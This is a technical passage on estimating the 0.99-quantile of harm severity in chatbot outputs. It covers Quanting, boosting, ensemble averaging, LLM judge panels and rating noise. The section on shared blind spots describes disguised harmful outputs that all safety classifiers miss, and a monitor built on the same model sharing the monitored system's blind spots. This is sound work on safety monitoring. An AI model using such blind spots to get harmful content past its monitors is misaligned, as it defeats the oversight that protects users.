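The weights turn each classifier into a test of whether the quantile lies above $t$. Let $p$ be the probability that an output with scores $x$ reaches $t$. Predicting no is wrong with probability $p$ and then incurs a loss of $\tau$, so its expected loss is $\tau p$. Predicting yes has an expected loss of $(1-\tau)(1-p)$, which is lower exactly when $p > 1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.99$, a classifier should therefore predict yes whenever the chance of reaching the threshold is above 1%.

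Constructed group A shows how the count works. Of its 1,000 outputs, 100 have a severity of at least 20, 15 have at least 40, and 10 have 45. With a threshold at every whole severity point from 1 to 100, ideal classifiers predict yes at each threshold up to 40, because at least 1.5% of outputs reach it. From 41 to 45 the share is exactly 1%, so yes and no have the same expected loss. Above 45 they predict no. The count of yeses is therefore between 40 and 45, which is also the range of predictions that minimise the check loss for this group.

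If the ratings are whole numbers, these 100 thresholds lose no information, because no rating falls between two of them. For continuous outcomes, Langford and colleagues note that $n$ evenly spaced thresholds add $1/n$ to the error bound.

### Why good classifiers give a good quantile

Regret is the difference between the loss a predictor has and the lowest loss any predictor could have. The main theoretical result for Quanting is that the regret of the quantile estimate is never larger than the regret of the classifiers. Write $Q(x)$ for the estimate, $c$ for the whole set of classifiers, and $e(c)$ for their expected weighted error, averaged over thresholds. Then

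$$E[\rho_\tau(Y - Q(x))] - E[\rho_\tau(Y - q_\tau(x))] \;\le\; e(c) - \min_{c'} e(c').$$

The proof starts by rewriting the check loss as a sum of classification errors. Take an orderly set of classifiers that predict yes at every threshold up to 40 and no at every threshold above it. For an output of severity 45, the five classifiers at thresholds 41 to 45 are wrong and each add 0.99 to the loss, for a total of 4.95. The check loss of predicting 40 is also 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. For an output of severity 0, all 40 yes predictions are wrong and each add 0.01, for a total of 0.4, which again equals the check loss. So an orderly set of classifiers has the same loss as predicting the highest threshold at which its classifiers predict yes.

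Real classifiers, trained separately, need not be orderly. They might predict yes up to 35, no from 36 to 38, and yes again from 39 to 43. Langford and colleagues handle this by writing the weighted error as

$$e(c) = \tau\,E[Y] + E\int_0^1 \bigl(P(Y < t \mid x) - \tau\bigr)\,c_t(x)\,dt,$$

where $c_t(x)$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each yes at threshold $t$ changes the error by $P(Y<t \mid x) - \tau$, and this amount can only grow as $t$ rises. For a fixed number of yeses, the cheapest arrangement therefore puts all of them on the lowest thresholds. Quanting keeps only the number of yeses, which amounts to making this rearrangement, so the check loss of $Q(x)$ is at most the error of the classifiers as they stood.

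The classifiers that predict yes when $P(Y<t \mid x)$ is below τ have the lowest possible error. They are orderly and switch from yes to no at the true quantile, so their error equals the check loss of the true quantile. Subtracting this error from both sides gives the lemma.

The result holds for any kind of classifier, and contradictory answers at neighbouring thresholds don't weaken it. However, it concerns loss and doesn't bound the error in coverage. It also doesn't establish how much data the classifiers need before their regret is small.

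### Lower loss with worse coverage

Langford and colleagues tested Quanting on four datasets at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, each time with 100 classifiers. One version used decision trees and the other logistic regression. They compared both versions with linear quantile regression and a kernel method. The kernel method can fit curves, but it was so slow that they could train it on only 3,000 rows of each of the three larger datasets. The table gives the check loss at level 0.9 and, in brackets, the coverage, which here means the share of test outcomes below the prediction.

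| Dataset (outcome) | Test rows | Linear | Kernel | Quanting, logistic | Quanting, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 16,280 | 3,332 (0.896) | 3,198 (0.899) | 3,029 (0.869) | 2,699 (0.880) |
| KDD-Cup 1998 (donation) | 4,870 | 1.22 (0.905) | 1.28 (0.877) | 1.36 (0.894) | 1.33 (0.902) |
| California Housing (house value) | 6,880 | 13,902 (0.901) | 12,906 (0.851) | 11,932 (0.883) | 9,740 (0.898) |
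| Boston Housing (house value) | 56 | 1.14 (0.893) | 0.63 (0.946) | 0.69 (0.929) | 0.58 (0.911) |

Quanting with trees had the lowest loss on three of the four datasets. The linear method did best on the donations dataset, where one predictor has a strong linear relation to the outcome. Langford and colleagues plotted the loss against the number of classifiers for two datasets, Adult and Boston Housing, and in both the loss levelled off at about 50 classifiers.

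On Adult, the tree version's loss was 19% lower than the linear method's, but its coverage was further from 0.9. Its coverage fell short by 0.020, meaning that about 12% of incomes were at or above its estimate instead of the intended 10%. With 16,280 test rows, chance would typically move coverage by only about 0.002, so it doesn't explain the shortfall.

Loss and coverage can disagree like this because coverage only counts exceedances. Suppose that half of the 2,000 outputs in the constructed test set come from a group that is always harmless. A model that ignores the scores and gives every output the same estimate, the 0.99-quantile of all severities, would have about 20 exceedances, which is the expected number. All of them would be in the riskier half, where the exceedance rate would be about 2%, so the estimate would be too low for that half and far above every severity in the harmless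 half. Overall coverage would still be correct despite these two errors, but the check loss penalises both.

The check loss also has a weakness at high quantile levels, where it can change little even when an estimate is far off. Suppose the estimate for some group is 10 points too low, so that coverage is 0.98 instead of 0.99 and there are twice as many exceedances as intended. The slope of the expected loss is $F(q) - \tau$, which is no steeper than 0.01 between the estimate and the true quantile, so the error adds at most 0.1 severity points to the expected loss. Random variation in a test set could easily hide a difference that small. A developer choosing between Quanting and boosting therefore needs to compare them on both coverage and check loss.

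### Thresholds that few outputs reach

The highest quantile level in these experiments was 0.9, where one yes weighs as much as nine nos. At 0.99, one yes weighs as much as 99 nos, and harm ratings give very few yeses at high thresholds. Suppose that 60 of the 6,000 outputs in the constructed fitting set reach a severity of 50, 12 reach 80 and 3 reach 95. The classifier for 95 then has only three positive examples to learn from.

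With trees, the weights make this worse. A leaf with one yes and 98 nos has a total weight of 0.99 for yes and 0.98 for no, so it predicts yes. Any leaf with fewer than 100 outputs therefore predicts yes if it contains even one yes. As in boosting, the remedy is to require large leaves.

Many classifiers don't accept weights, so Langford and colleagues discarded examples at random, keeping each yes with probability τ and each no with probability 1 − τ, and trained an unweighted classifier on what was left. They say this doesn't significantly affect how much data the method needs. That claim is hard to rely on at level 0.99. For the threshold of 50, discarding would keep about 59 of the 60 yeses and about 59 of the 5,940 nos, so the classifier would train on about 120 of the 6,000 outputs, while a learner that accepts weights could use them all.

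Quanting has one advantage over boosting for this problem. The early rounds of boosting don't use a base classifier's ability to separate moderate from extreme harm. In Quanting, the classifier for threshold 80 has to make that separation, and it can rely on different scores than the classifier for threshold 20 does. This helps only if there are enough severe outputs to learn from, and twelve is probably too few.

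The five base classifiers can't replace trained threshold classifiers, for example by giving an output flagged by three of them a severity of 60. Each base classifier learned a single question, roughly "is this harmful?", and at the usual threshold of 0.5 a flag means that harm is more likely than not, whereas Quanting needs a yes whenever the chance is above 1%. All five might flag a crude insult, giving it a severity of 100, while only one might recognise a disguised recipe for a poison, giving it 20. The five scores can serve as inputs to the threshold classifiers, but those classifiers still have to be trained on human severity ratings.

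### When boosted probabilities drift to 0 and 1

A developer could instead estimate the probability of reaching each threshold and find the threshold where it falls to 1%. The same models would then work for every quantile level, without unequal weights. But the probabilities have to be accurate near 1%, and a model that classifies well can still get them badly wrong.

Mease, Wyner and Buja (2007), in *Boosted Classification Trees and Class Probability/Quantile Estimation*, demonstrated this for AdaBoost and LogitBoost, two standard boosting methods for yes-or-no outcomes. They simulated 1,000 points spread evenly over a square. The probability of a yes was 1 near the centre and fell steadily to 0 further out. After 5 rounds, both methods estimated these probabilities fairly well. After 800 rounds, LogitBoost gave almost every point a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, and AdaBoost had the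 same problem to a lesser degree. The boundary where yes becomes more likely than no remained accurate throughout.

This happens because enough trees can separate the yeses and nos in the training data completely. Once they do, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further from zero, so the size of a score depends mostly on the number of rounds. In a simulation with ten predictors, Mease and colleagues tracked the points whose true probability was between 0.7 and 0.8. The AdaBoost scores for these points should have been between 0.42 and 0.69, but by round 800 the median was above 6, which corresponds to a probability above 0.99999. This doesn't harm classification, which uses only the sign of the score.

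This drift would badly distort an upper quantile of severity. With a cut-off of 1%, an output with a 3% chance of reaching severity 60 should get a yes at that threshold. If the model pushes that probability down to nearly 0, the output gets a no, and the 1% cut-off works like a 50% cut-off. The supposed 99th percentile then falls towards the median, which is 0 for most chatbot outputs.

Mease and colleagues propose a remedy, JOUS-Boost, which combines over- or under-sampling with "jittering". To find where the probability of a yes exceeds some cut-off $q$, it changes the mix of yeses and nos so that a probability of $q$ in the original data becomes one half in the new data, then runs ordinary AdaBoost. For $q$ = 0.9, this means nine copies of every no. Exact copies work only for a limited number of rounds, because boosting treats identical points as one point with a larger starting weight,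 and the influence of the starting weights fades. In the square simulation, the estimated region for $q$ = 0.9 was reasonable after 50 rounds but by 1,000 had begun to revert to the region for one half. Jittering, which adds a little random noise to the predictors of the copies, prevented this even after 5,000 rounds.

The same fading would affect Quanting if a developer trained the threshold classifiers with AdaBoost and supplied τ and 1 − τ only as starting weights. Jittered copies avoid this, but a 1% cut-off requires 99 versions of every yes. At the threshold of 80, the 12 outputs labelled yes become 1,188 rows that still contain only 12 human ratings.

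Mease and colleagues estimated probabilities with JOUS-Boost, which runs AdaBoost at nine cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9 and records where the answer changes. In a noisy simulation with 500 training points, the squared error of the probabilities was 0.19 with plain AdaBoost, 0.07 with JOUS-Boost and 0.06 with random forests, which average many separately grown trees. Random forests also beat JOUS-Boost on both of the real datasets with categorical predictors. With 5,000 training points in the same simulation, plain AdaBoost matched JOUS-Boost at 0.03, so the drift doesn't always do harm within 800 rounds. Mease and colleagues didn't test slower learning rates or other forms of regularization, which are now routine. Their results are a good reason to check boosted probabilities before using them, but they only weakly support choosing JOUS-Boost, whose published grid can't produce any estimate below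 0.05.

The word "quantile" in their title is also misleading here. Mease and colleagues use it for a cut-off $q$ on the probability of a yes, so their "0.9 quantile" is the boundary of the region where that probability exceeds 0.9, not a level of severity. For a single threshold classifier, the severity quantile at level $\tau$ corresponds to $q = 1 - \tau$, so the 0.99 severity quantile corresponds to $q = 0.01$.

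### Averaging quantiles or averaging distributions

Suppose several models have each produced an estimate for the same output. The simplest way to combine them is to average their 0.99-quantiles. The alternative is to average their probabilities at every severity, which gives a mixture distribution, also known as a linear pool, and to take the 0.99-quantile of that. With $F_i$ for the distribution from model $i$ and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the two results are

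$$\bar q_\tau = \sum_i w_i F_i^{-1}(\tau) \qquad\text{and}\qquad q^{\text{mix}}_\tau = \inf\Bigl\{y : \sum_i w_i F_i(y) \ge \tau\Bigr\}.$$

They can be far apart. The table shows three constructed pairs of estimates with equal weights.

| First model | Second model | Average of the 0.99-quantiles | 0.99-quantile of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Normal, mean 10, standard deviation 1 | 7.3 | 12.1 |
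| Always 0 | 1.5% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 3% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 50 | 100 |

In the first pair, the separate 99th percentiles are 2.3 and 12.3, and their average is 7.3. In the mixture, nearly all of the top 1% comes from the second model, so the mixture's 99th percentile is that model's 98th percentile, 12.1. If each model is right half the time, about half of all outcomes exceed 7.3. If both models are noisy versions of a single true distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, then 7.3 is correct and 12.1 is far too high.

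Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend averaging quantiles when the differences between models resemble sampling error, and averaging distributions when the differences represent real alternatives. They tested this on simulated epidemics, using models that disagreed about whether immunity wears off. This disagreement mattered greatly for total cases over a year, and averaging distributions scored better in 84% of simulated outcomes. For the weekly peak, the models differed mainly in their transmission rates, and averaging quantiles scored better in 54% of outcomes, rising to 71% when the true rate was the average of the models' rates. They warn that averaging quantiles in the wrong setting may underestimate extreme events, and that averaging distributions in the wrong setting overestimates them.

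Other evidence conflicts on which average is better. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the two averages have the same mean but the quantile average always has the lower variance, which they saw as an advantage. When the individual forecasts are well calibrated, averaging their probabilities gives a distribution that is too wide. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) traces this concern through several earlier papers. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), averaging quantiles also does better when individual forecasts have large biases.

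Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, reached the opposite conclusion from 49 studies in which human experts had given percentiles for quantities with known true values. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the averaged quantiles as inaccurate in 28 of the studies and the equal-weight mixtures in only two. Cooke points out that the spread of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts' means are, so the result looks as certain when they strongly disagree as when they agree. Only 140 of the 530 experts would have passed the same test individually. A mixture widens the result, which helps when the individual estimates are too narrow. Consistent with this, Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, report that simple mixtures tend to be too wide for short-term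 forecasts, while a trimmed mixture did best for longer-term COVID-19 predictions, where the models were more overconfident.

Most of this work concerns whole distributions, and a wider distribution does not always have a higher 0.99-quantile. In the second pair in the table, the mixture has the larger variance, but its 0.99-quantile is 0 because the chance of severity 100 is only 0.75%. The average of the two models' quantiles is 50, a severity to which neither model assigns any probability. If the second model's estimate rises from 1.5% to 3%, the mixture's quantile jumps to 100 and the average stays at 50. Rare, severe harms look more like these pairs than like two normal curves, so the usual rule that mixtures are the cautious choice can fail.

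For the five base classifiers in the constructed example, neither average is a good substitute for fitting one model to all five scores. Suppose a developer fits a separate quantile model to each score, and an output with instructions for a weapon gets an estimate of 80 from the weapons classifier's score and 5 from each of the other four. The average is 20. A mixture preserves more of the high estimate, but if the other four models put almost no probability on high severities, it returns only the 95th percentile of the weapons model. Taking a median or trimming the extremes can help against a faulty forecast, but here it would discard the estimate from the one classifier that detected the threat. A joint model can learn from the ratings that a high weapons score matters even when the other scores are low. Averaging also cannot correct an error that all five classifiers share.

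Averaging quantiles is more useful for repeated fits of the same model, such as boosted models trained on different random subsets of the 6,000 outputs. These fits differ mostly by sampling error, and averaging reduces the influence of any single rating on the estimate. A mixture is suitable when two teams rate severity under different guidelines and either might rate the next output, because it describes the rating from a team picked at random.

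Calculating a mixture's 0.99-quantile also requires more information than the separate models' 0.99-quantiles. The mixture's quantile lies between the lowest and highest of these, so a developer needs to know how much probability the models with lower estimates assign to severities above their own 0.99-quantile. If each model reports only a few quantiles, the developer has to assume the shape of the tail. The software that Shandross and colleagues describe assumes a normal tail by default, which would be a poor guess for ratings that are mostly 0 and occasionally 90. Models that estimate the probability of reaching each severity threshold avoid this problem, because the developer can average those probabilities and find the severity at which the average falls to 1%.

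## How errors in classifiers and labels reach the tail estimate

Combining several classifiers reduces the errors they make independently, but not the errors they share. A weak classifier mostly makes the estimated quantile less informative, because the model never treats a score as the true severity. Errors in the human ratings are more serious because the model learns severity from those ratings, so a wrong rating can directly push the estimate up or down.

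### How much an extra classifier adds

Suppose each of $m$ classifiers measures severity with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of $m$ variances of σ² and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\,r\sigma^2}{m^2} = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right).$$

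If the errors were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Averaging $m$ correlated classifiers therefore reduces the variance as much as averaging $m/(1+(m-1)r)$ independent ones. At $r = 0.4$, five classifiers are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones and 32 are equivalent to 2.4. The equivalent number never exceeds $1/r$, which is 2.5 here, however many classifiers are added. When all the variances and correlations are equal, no weighted average has a lower variance than the plain average.

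*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) derives the same limit for panels of language models that judge the outputs of other models. On two benchmarks of answer quality, the judges' scores had average correlations between 0.49 and 0.71. These figures probably overstate the shared error, since two accurate judges would agree even if their mistakes were unrelated. A more direct measure is the correlation between judges in whether they come close to the reference score on each item. It was 0.45 to 0.53, which makes three judges worth about 1.5 independent ones.

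### Blind spots that an average correlation hides

An upper quantile depends on rare outputs, and an average correlation between classifiers contains little information about them. Suppose each of five classifiers misses 20% of harmful outputs. If their misses were independent, all five would miss 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of harmful outputs. But if one type of harm makes up 5% of harmful outputs and every classifier misses it, all five miss at least 5%, more than 150 times as many.

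The correlation between the classifiers' misses doesn't show this. If the classifiers miss the remaining types independently, the correlation between any two classifiers' misses is only 0.21. The table compares this case with others in which each classifier has the same 20% miss rate.

| How the misses are arranged | Correlation between two classifiers | Harmful outputs that all five miss |
|---|---|---|
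| Independent | 0 | 0.032% |
| Any two or more misses always leave exactly one classifier that catches the output | 0.21 | 0% |
| Outputs vary smoothly in how hard they are to detect | 0.21 | 1.2% |
| One type, 5% of the total, escapes all five | 0.21 | 5.0% |

The smooth case assumes that the chance of a miss follows a beta distribution across outputs. An operator who knew only the miss rates and the correlations couldn't tell the last three rows apart. To find a shared blind spot, people have to look for harmful outputs without the classifiers' help and count those that all the classifiers score low.

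A blind spot shared by all the classifiers can leave the fitted quantile correct until the harmful outputs they miss become more common. Suppose 5,000 of the 6,000 outputs in the constructed fitting set get low scores from all five classifiers. Ten of these are disguised poison recipes that raters put at severity 80, and the rest have severity 0. The recipes make up 0.2% of the low-scoring outputs, so the fitted 0.99-quantile for this group is correctly 0. But if users learn the disguise and recipes grow to 2% of the low-scoring outputs, the true quantile becomes 80. The scores look the same, so the estimate stays at 0. A monitor built on the same language model as the system it monitors can have this problem too.

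Adding a classifier that detects the disguise would help far more than adding one that improves average accuracy. The new classifier could be worse than the other five on ordinary harms, because the boosted model can learn to use its score only when that score is high.

### Panels of models compared with people

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how much a large panel adds. In their check on toxicity, 32 language models labelled 1,000 online comments as toxic or not. At least 50 people had already labelled each comment, casting 176,251 votes in total. For each comment, Li and colleagues compared the share of models that called it toxic with the share of people who did.

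A panel's error can be converted into an equivalent number of people. If $J$ is the expected squared error of a randomly chosen person's label, the average label of $n$ people chosen independently has an expected squared error of $J/n$. A panel with squared error $E$ is therefore as accurate as $J/E$ people. On the toxic comments, a panel of 32 models was about as accurate as 1.5 people.

The main experiments used a slightly different panel of 32 models on three language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, each with 1,000 items and 100 human labels per item. The table shows three ways of calculating the panel's effective size.

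| What the calculation uses | Toxic comments | Three language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each model agrees with the most common human label | 1.7 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| How far the panel's label shares are from the human shares | 1.5 | 2.3 to 3.8 |
| How varied the models' errors are | 2.8 | 4.2 to 6.5 |

On the three language tasks, Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would raise the second figure only to between 2.4 and 4.0. The third figure is higher because it counts different patterns of error whether or not they cancel out in an average. A boosted model can weight classifiers unequally, so it might use some variety that averaging loses. But more variety does not guarantee more accuracy. Li and colleagues construct a four-judge panel in which rearranging the errors raises variety by 14% and the panel's squared error by 25%.

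Asking the same models again in a different way added little independent information. When Li and colleagues reordered the answer options, many labels changed, but in 86 of 91 comparisons the new labels were more closely associated with the other models' errors than they would have been if the changes were independent. An operator who runs one classifier with five prompts should therefore not expect five independent scores.

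Choosing the panel more carefully worked better. Li and colleagues compared the five most accurate models with panels that replaced one or two of them. On the toxic comments, the best replacement raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and increased the number of people the panel was worth by 28%, from only 1.2. Across all the tasks, they replaced models from the top six, which were strong but made the same mistakes as each other, with models that ranked 15th or lower in individual accuracy. These gains may be overestimated because Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same items.

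Noisy human labels also make classifiers look more alike than they are. When Li and colleagues used 5 human labels per item instead of 100, the variety figure fell from 4.2 to 3.4 on one task and from about 6.5 to about 4.3 on the others. An error in the human label is part of every model's measured error for that item, so it looks like a shared mistake. If rating noise has variance $v$ and is unrelated to the classifiers' errors, the measured correlation is

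$$r_{\text{measured}} = \frac{r\sigma^2 + v}{\sigma^2 + v}.$$

If $r = 0.4$ and $v = σ²$, the measured correlation is 0.7. Five classifiers would seem equivalent to 1.3 independent ones instead of 1.9.

The toxicity figures are also limited as evidence about severe harm. Li and colleagues took 200 comments from each of five bands, ranging from comments that few people called toxic to comments that nearly everyone did. The sample therefore has many borderline comments, and the results mostly reflect how models handle those. They don't measure how often all 32 models miss a disguised poison recipe.

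### Judges that fail completely

Some errors are software failures rather than misjudgements. If a judge returns an answer that the surrounding program can't read, the program may record a score of 0. Acharya and colleagues found that this happened in an average of 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, multilingual benchmark. The smallest judge failed on 33% of the multilingual benchmark's prompts.

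Averaging does not remove this kind of error. If each judge has a 3% chance of returning 0 for an output with severity 80, the expected average is 2.4 points too low, however many judges there are. Acharya and colleagues propose replacing the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. When each judge gives only one score, this is the ordinary median.

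They tested the idea by artificially corrupting the scores of 13 judges, at rates of up to 50%. In one test, each corrupted score was a random mix of the highest and lowest marks for qualities such as correctness and coherence. At a corruption rate of 30%, a single judge with 675 billion parameters had 1.31 times the error of a panel of three judges with 38 billion parameters in total. This comparison favours the panel, because the single judge's scores were corrupted at the same rate, with no other judges' scores to offset the bad ones. The gains were far larger when the corrupted scores lay well outside the scale, but a simple range check would catch nearly all such scores.

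Taking the median of different classifiers' scores would discard a correct warning that only one of them gives. The median therefore suits repeated answers from one judge to the same question, while classifiers that look for different harms should remain separate inputs. Failed answers should go into the data as missing values, because a 0 would look like a confident judgement that the output is harmless. Many decision-tree programs can handle missing values as a separate branch.

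### Mixed and uniform ensembles

If models from one family share blind spots, an ensemble of different models should do better than several copies of one. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HeteroGuard* with six small judges from different families. They formed all 20 possible groups of three and flagged a response when at least two judges in the group called it harmful. They compared these groups with a uniform ensemble of three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, whose verdicts could differ because each copy sampled its words at random. Both kinds of ensemble judged five chatbots' responses to the same 5,000 prompts.

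One example from the study shows the hoped-for mechanism. A chatbot wrote a story in which girls taunt and humiliate a sexist boy. All three copies of Llama labeled it safe, while two of the three judges in a mixed group labeled it harmful, as did the reference model. The overall results are less clear. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that were harmful, and the mixed figures are medians over the 20 groups.

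| Chatbot | Precision, mixed / uniform | True positive rate, mixed / uniform | False positive rate, mixed / uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 52.5% / 43.6% | 43.6% / 49.6% | 3.5% / 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 28.7% / 23.6% | 41.4% / 51.4% | 4.7% / 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 8.6% / 8.9% | 21.6% / 30.6% | 2.9% / 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.1% / 32.8% | 49.5% / 37.9% | 10.8% / 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% / 34.0% | 68.2% / 36.6% | 12.9% / 4.8% |

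The HeteroGuard paper emphasises the better precision on the two GLM chatbots. In every row, however, the ensemble with fewer false alarms also caught fewer harmful responses. Changing the threshold could produce the same pattern without improving detection. Because the uniform ensemble used only Llama, the comparison also can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of replacing Llama.

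The reference labels came from a large Qwen model, which may share errors with the small Qwen judge in the pool. A second model agreed with the reference labels on 99 of 100 responses. This check appears as "human validation" in one figure, although the text describes the annotator as a frontier model. The large Qwen model had labeled only nine of those responses harmful, so the check provides little information about rare harms.

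The results still matter for an upper quantile because both kinds of ensemble missed so many harmful responses. The reported rates imply that, among the responses the uniform ensemble did not flag, about 2% to 4% were harmful for four of the chatbots and about 0.7% for phi-4. For those four chatbots the share is above 1%, so the 0.99-quantile of harm among unflagged responses would be in the harmful range. Half of the prompts were malicious or borderline, so the share of harmful responses would be lower in ordinary use.

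The share of harmful responses rose with each additional judge that voted "harmful". This is another reason to give a fitted model all the separate scores instead of one majority vote.

### Noise in the severity ratings

Errors in the ratings affect the quantile even if the classifiers are perfect. Suppose the true severities of outputs with the same scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Their 0.99-quantile is then 23.3 points above the mean. If each rating also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 10, the variances add, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 14.1. The 0.99-quantile of the ratings is 32.9 points above the mean, so the noise has raised the estimate by almost 10 points.

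This noise would cancel out as the data grew if a model were predicting average severity, but it doesn't cancel out in an upper quantile, because a million noisy ratings have the same inflated spread as a thousand. Averaging several ratings of each output reduces this inflation. If true severity has standard deviation $s$, the noise in one rating has variance $v$, and each output gets $k$ ratings, the 0.99-quantile of the averaged ratings lies $2.326\sqrt{s^2 + v/k}$ above the mean.

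| Ratings averaged per output | Standard deviation of the remaining noise | 0.99-quantile, points above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 32.9 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 28.5 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 26.0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 24.0 |
| No noise | 0 | 23.3 |

Rating the same outputs repeatedly leaves fewer ratings for new ones. With 10,000 ratings, a developer could rate 10,000 outputs once, with about 100 of them in the worst 1%, or 2,500 outputs four times, with about 25 in the worst 1%. Rating more outputs doesn't remove the bias that noisy ratings cause in an upper quantile. Li and colleagues cite work showing that large labelling budgets can favour labelling more items over relabelling the same ones, but that work makes particular assumptions about comparing yes-or-no results and doesn't carry over to upper quantiles. A compromise is to rate every output once or twice and a random subset many times to measure the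 noise.

Most severity ratings are 0. Harmless outputs can only be misrated too high, so careless ratings of them can raise the quantile but never lower it. Suppose raters carelessly give a 60 to five of 1,000 harmless outputs. The 0.99-quantile is still 0, because 99.5% of the ratings are 0. If they do this to 15 outputs, the 0.99-quantile jumps to 60. The 0.99-quantile tolerates gross errors in up to 1% of the ratings, but beyond that it can be completely wrong.

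Averaging works poorly against this type of error. If each rater makes the mistake 1.5% of the time and two people rate every output, about 3% of the outputs have an average of 30 or more, and the 0.99-quantile is 30. The median of three ratings works much better, because it is wrong only if at least two raters make the mistake on the same output. This happens about 0.07% of the time, so the quantile returns to 0.

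Replacing ratings with predictions causes the opposite error. To save money, a developer might have people rate some outputs, train a model to predict the average rating, and use its predictions as labels for the rest. Predicted averages vary less than real ratings. In the normal example, if the predictions explain half of the variance, their standard deviation is 7.1, and the 0.99-quantile appears to be 16.4 points above the mean instead of 23.3.

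The effect is stronger if the predictions use only the five classifier scores. Every output in constructed group A has the same scores, so every output would get the same predicted severity, the group's mean of 2.35. The 0.99-quantile of the predicted labels would therefore also be 2.35, while the 0.99-quantile of the real ratings is 40. A judge that reads the whole text can preserve some of the variation, but a judge trained to predict average ratings will still tend to rate extreme cases too close to the average. A developer who has to use predicted labels should predict a full distribution of ratings for each output and draw random values from it.

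### When raters disagree

All of this treats disagreement between raters as noise around a true severity. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on human labels to argue that this variation need not be removable noise. They aim to estimate the full distribution of human labels. An older approach, which they trace to Dawid and Skene (1979), assumes that each item has one true label and estimates how often each annotator gets it wrong.

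The choice between these views can change the estimate greatly. Suppose ten people rate a joke about disabled people. Nine of them give it 5, and one, who is disabled, gives it 80. The median is 5 and the mean is 12.5. A randomly chosen rater would give it 5 with probability 90% and 80 with probability 10%, so the 0.99-quantile of that rating is 80. If the disabled rater, who has the most relevant experience, is right, taking the median discards the best information available.

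For the same reason, the figure of 32.9 in the normal example is correct if the goal is to estimate how severe a random person would consider the output, but wrong if the goal is to estimate how severe people consider it on average. A developer needs to decide which of these to estimate before collecting any ratings.

Some disagreement is noise, however, and repeated ratings can help identify it. If the same person rates the same output twice, some weeks apart, the difference reflects carelessness or changes of mood, whereas differences that persist between people reflect how they judge harm. Suppose that 40 of the 100 units of noise variance in the normal example come from people rating the same output differently on different occasions. Removing only this part leaves a variance of 160, so the 0.99-quantile of a random person's considered judgement would be 29.4 points above the mean.

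Persistent differences between raters, like those between the DisaBench annotators, also mean that it matters who rates which outputs. If the strictest annotator happened to rate most of the outputs in one classifier's speciality, the model would learn that high scores from that classifier indicate greater severity. Assigning outputs to raters at random prevents this. Keeping every individual rating lets the developer compute the quantile both for an average of raters and for a random rater. A large gap between the two would show that the tail consists mostly of outputs that people disagree about.

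### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Sometimes a developer has human labels for a few thousand outputs and a judge's labels for many more. The developer can then try to estimate how common a harm is by correcting the judge's flags for its known error rates. Let θ be the true rate of harmful outputs, and write TPR and FPR for the judge's true positive rate and false positive rate. The share of outputs that the judge flags is

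$$f = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,\theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{f - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Suppose that 0.1% of outputs are harmful and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The judge flags 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.001 = 1.09% of outputs, almost 11 times the true rate. With the right error rates, the formula recovers the 0.1% exactly. The table shows the formula's estimates when the developer assumes slightly wrong error rates.

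| Assumed true positive rate | Assumed false positive rate | Corrected estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00% | 0.100% |
| 90% | 1.05% | 0.044% |
| 90% | 0.95% | 0.156% |
| 90% | 1.10% | below zero |
| 80% | 1.00% | 0.113% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the false positive rate cuts the estimate by more than half, while an error of 10 points in the true positive rate changes it by 13%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that, for small errors in the assumed rates, an error in the true positive rate causes θ/(1 − θ) times as much bias as an equal error in the false positive rate. At θ = 0.1%, an error in the false positive rate therefore causes about a thousand times as much bias as an equal error in the true positive rate.

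The false positive rate is hard to estimate precisely enough for this correction. A standard error of 0.05 percentage points would require about 40,000 harmless outputs that people have checked. With the 2,000 calibration outputs in the constructed example, the standard error is 0.22 points, more than twice the rate of harm the developer wants to measure. Counting the harmful outputs among those 2,000 directly would estimate the rate of harm with a standard error of 0.07 points, so in this case the corrected estimate is worse than one that ignores the judge.

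The false positive rate can also change with the traffic. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless prompts that look unsafe. If such prompts replaced just over 1% of ordinary traffic, the false positive rate of a judge that also flagged 5% of them would rise from 1% to 1.05%. A developer who still assumed 1% would see the estimated rate of harm rise from 0.10% to 0.16%, although nothing harmful had been added.

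### Tests and estimates that allow for uncertain error rates

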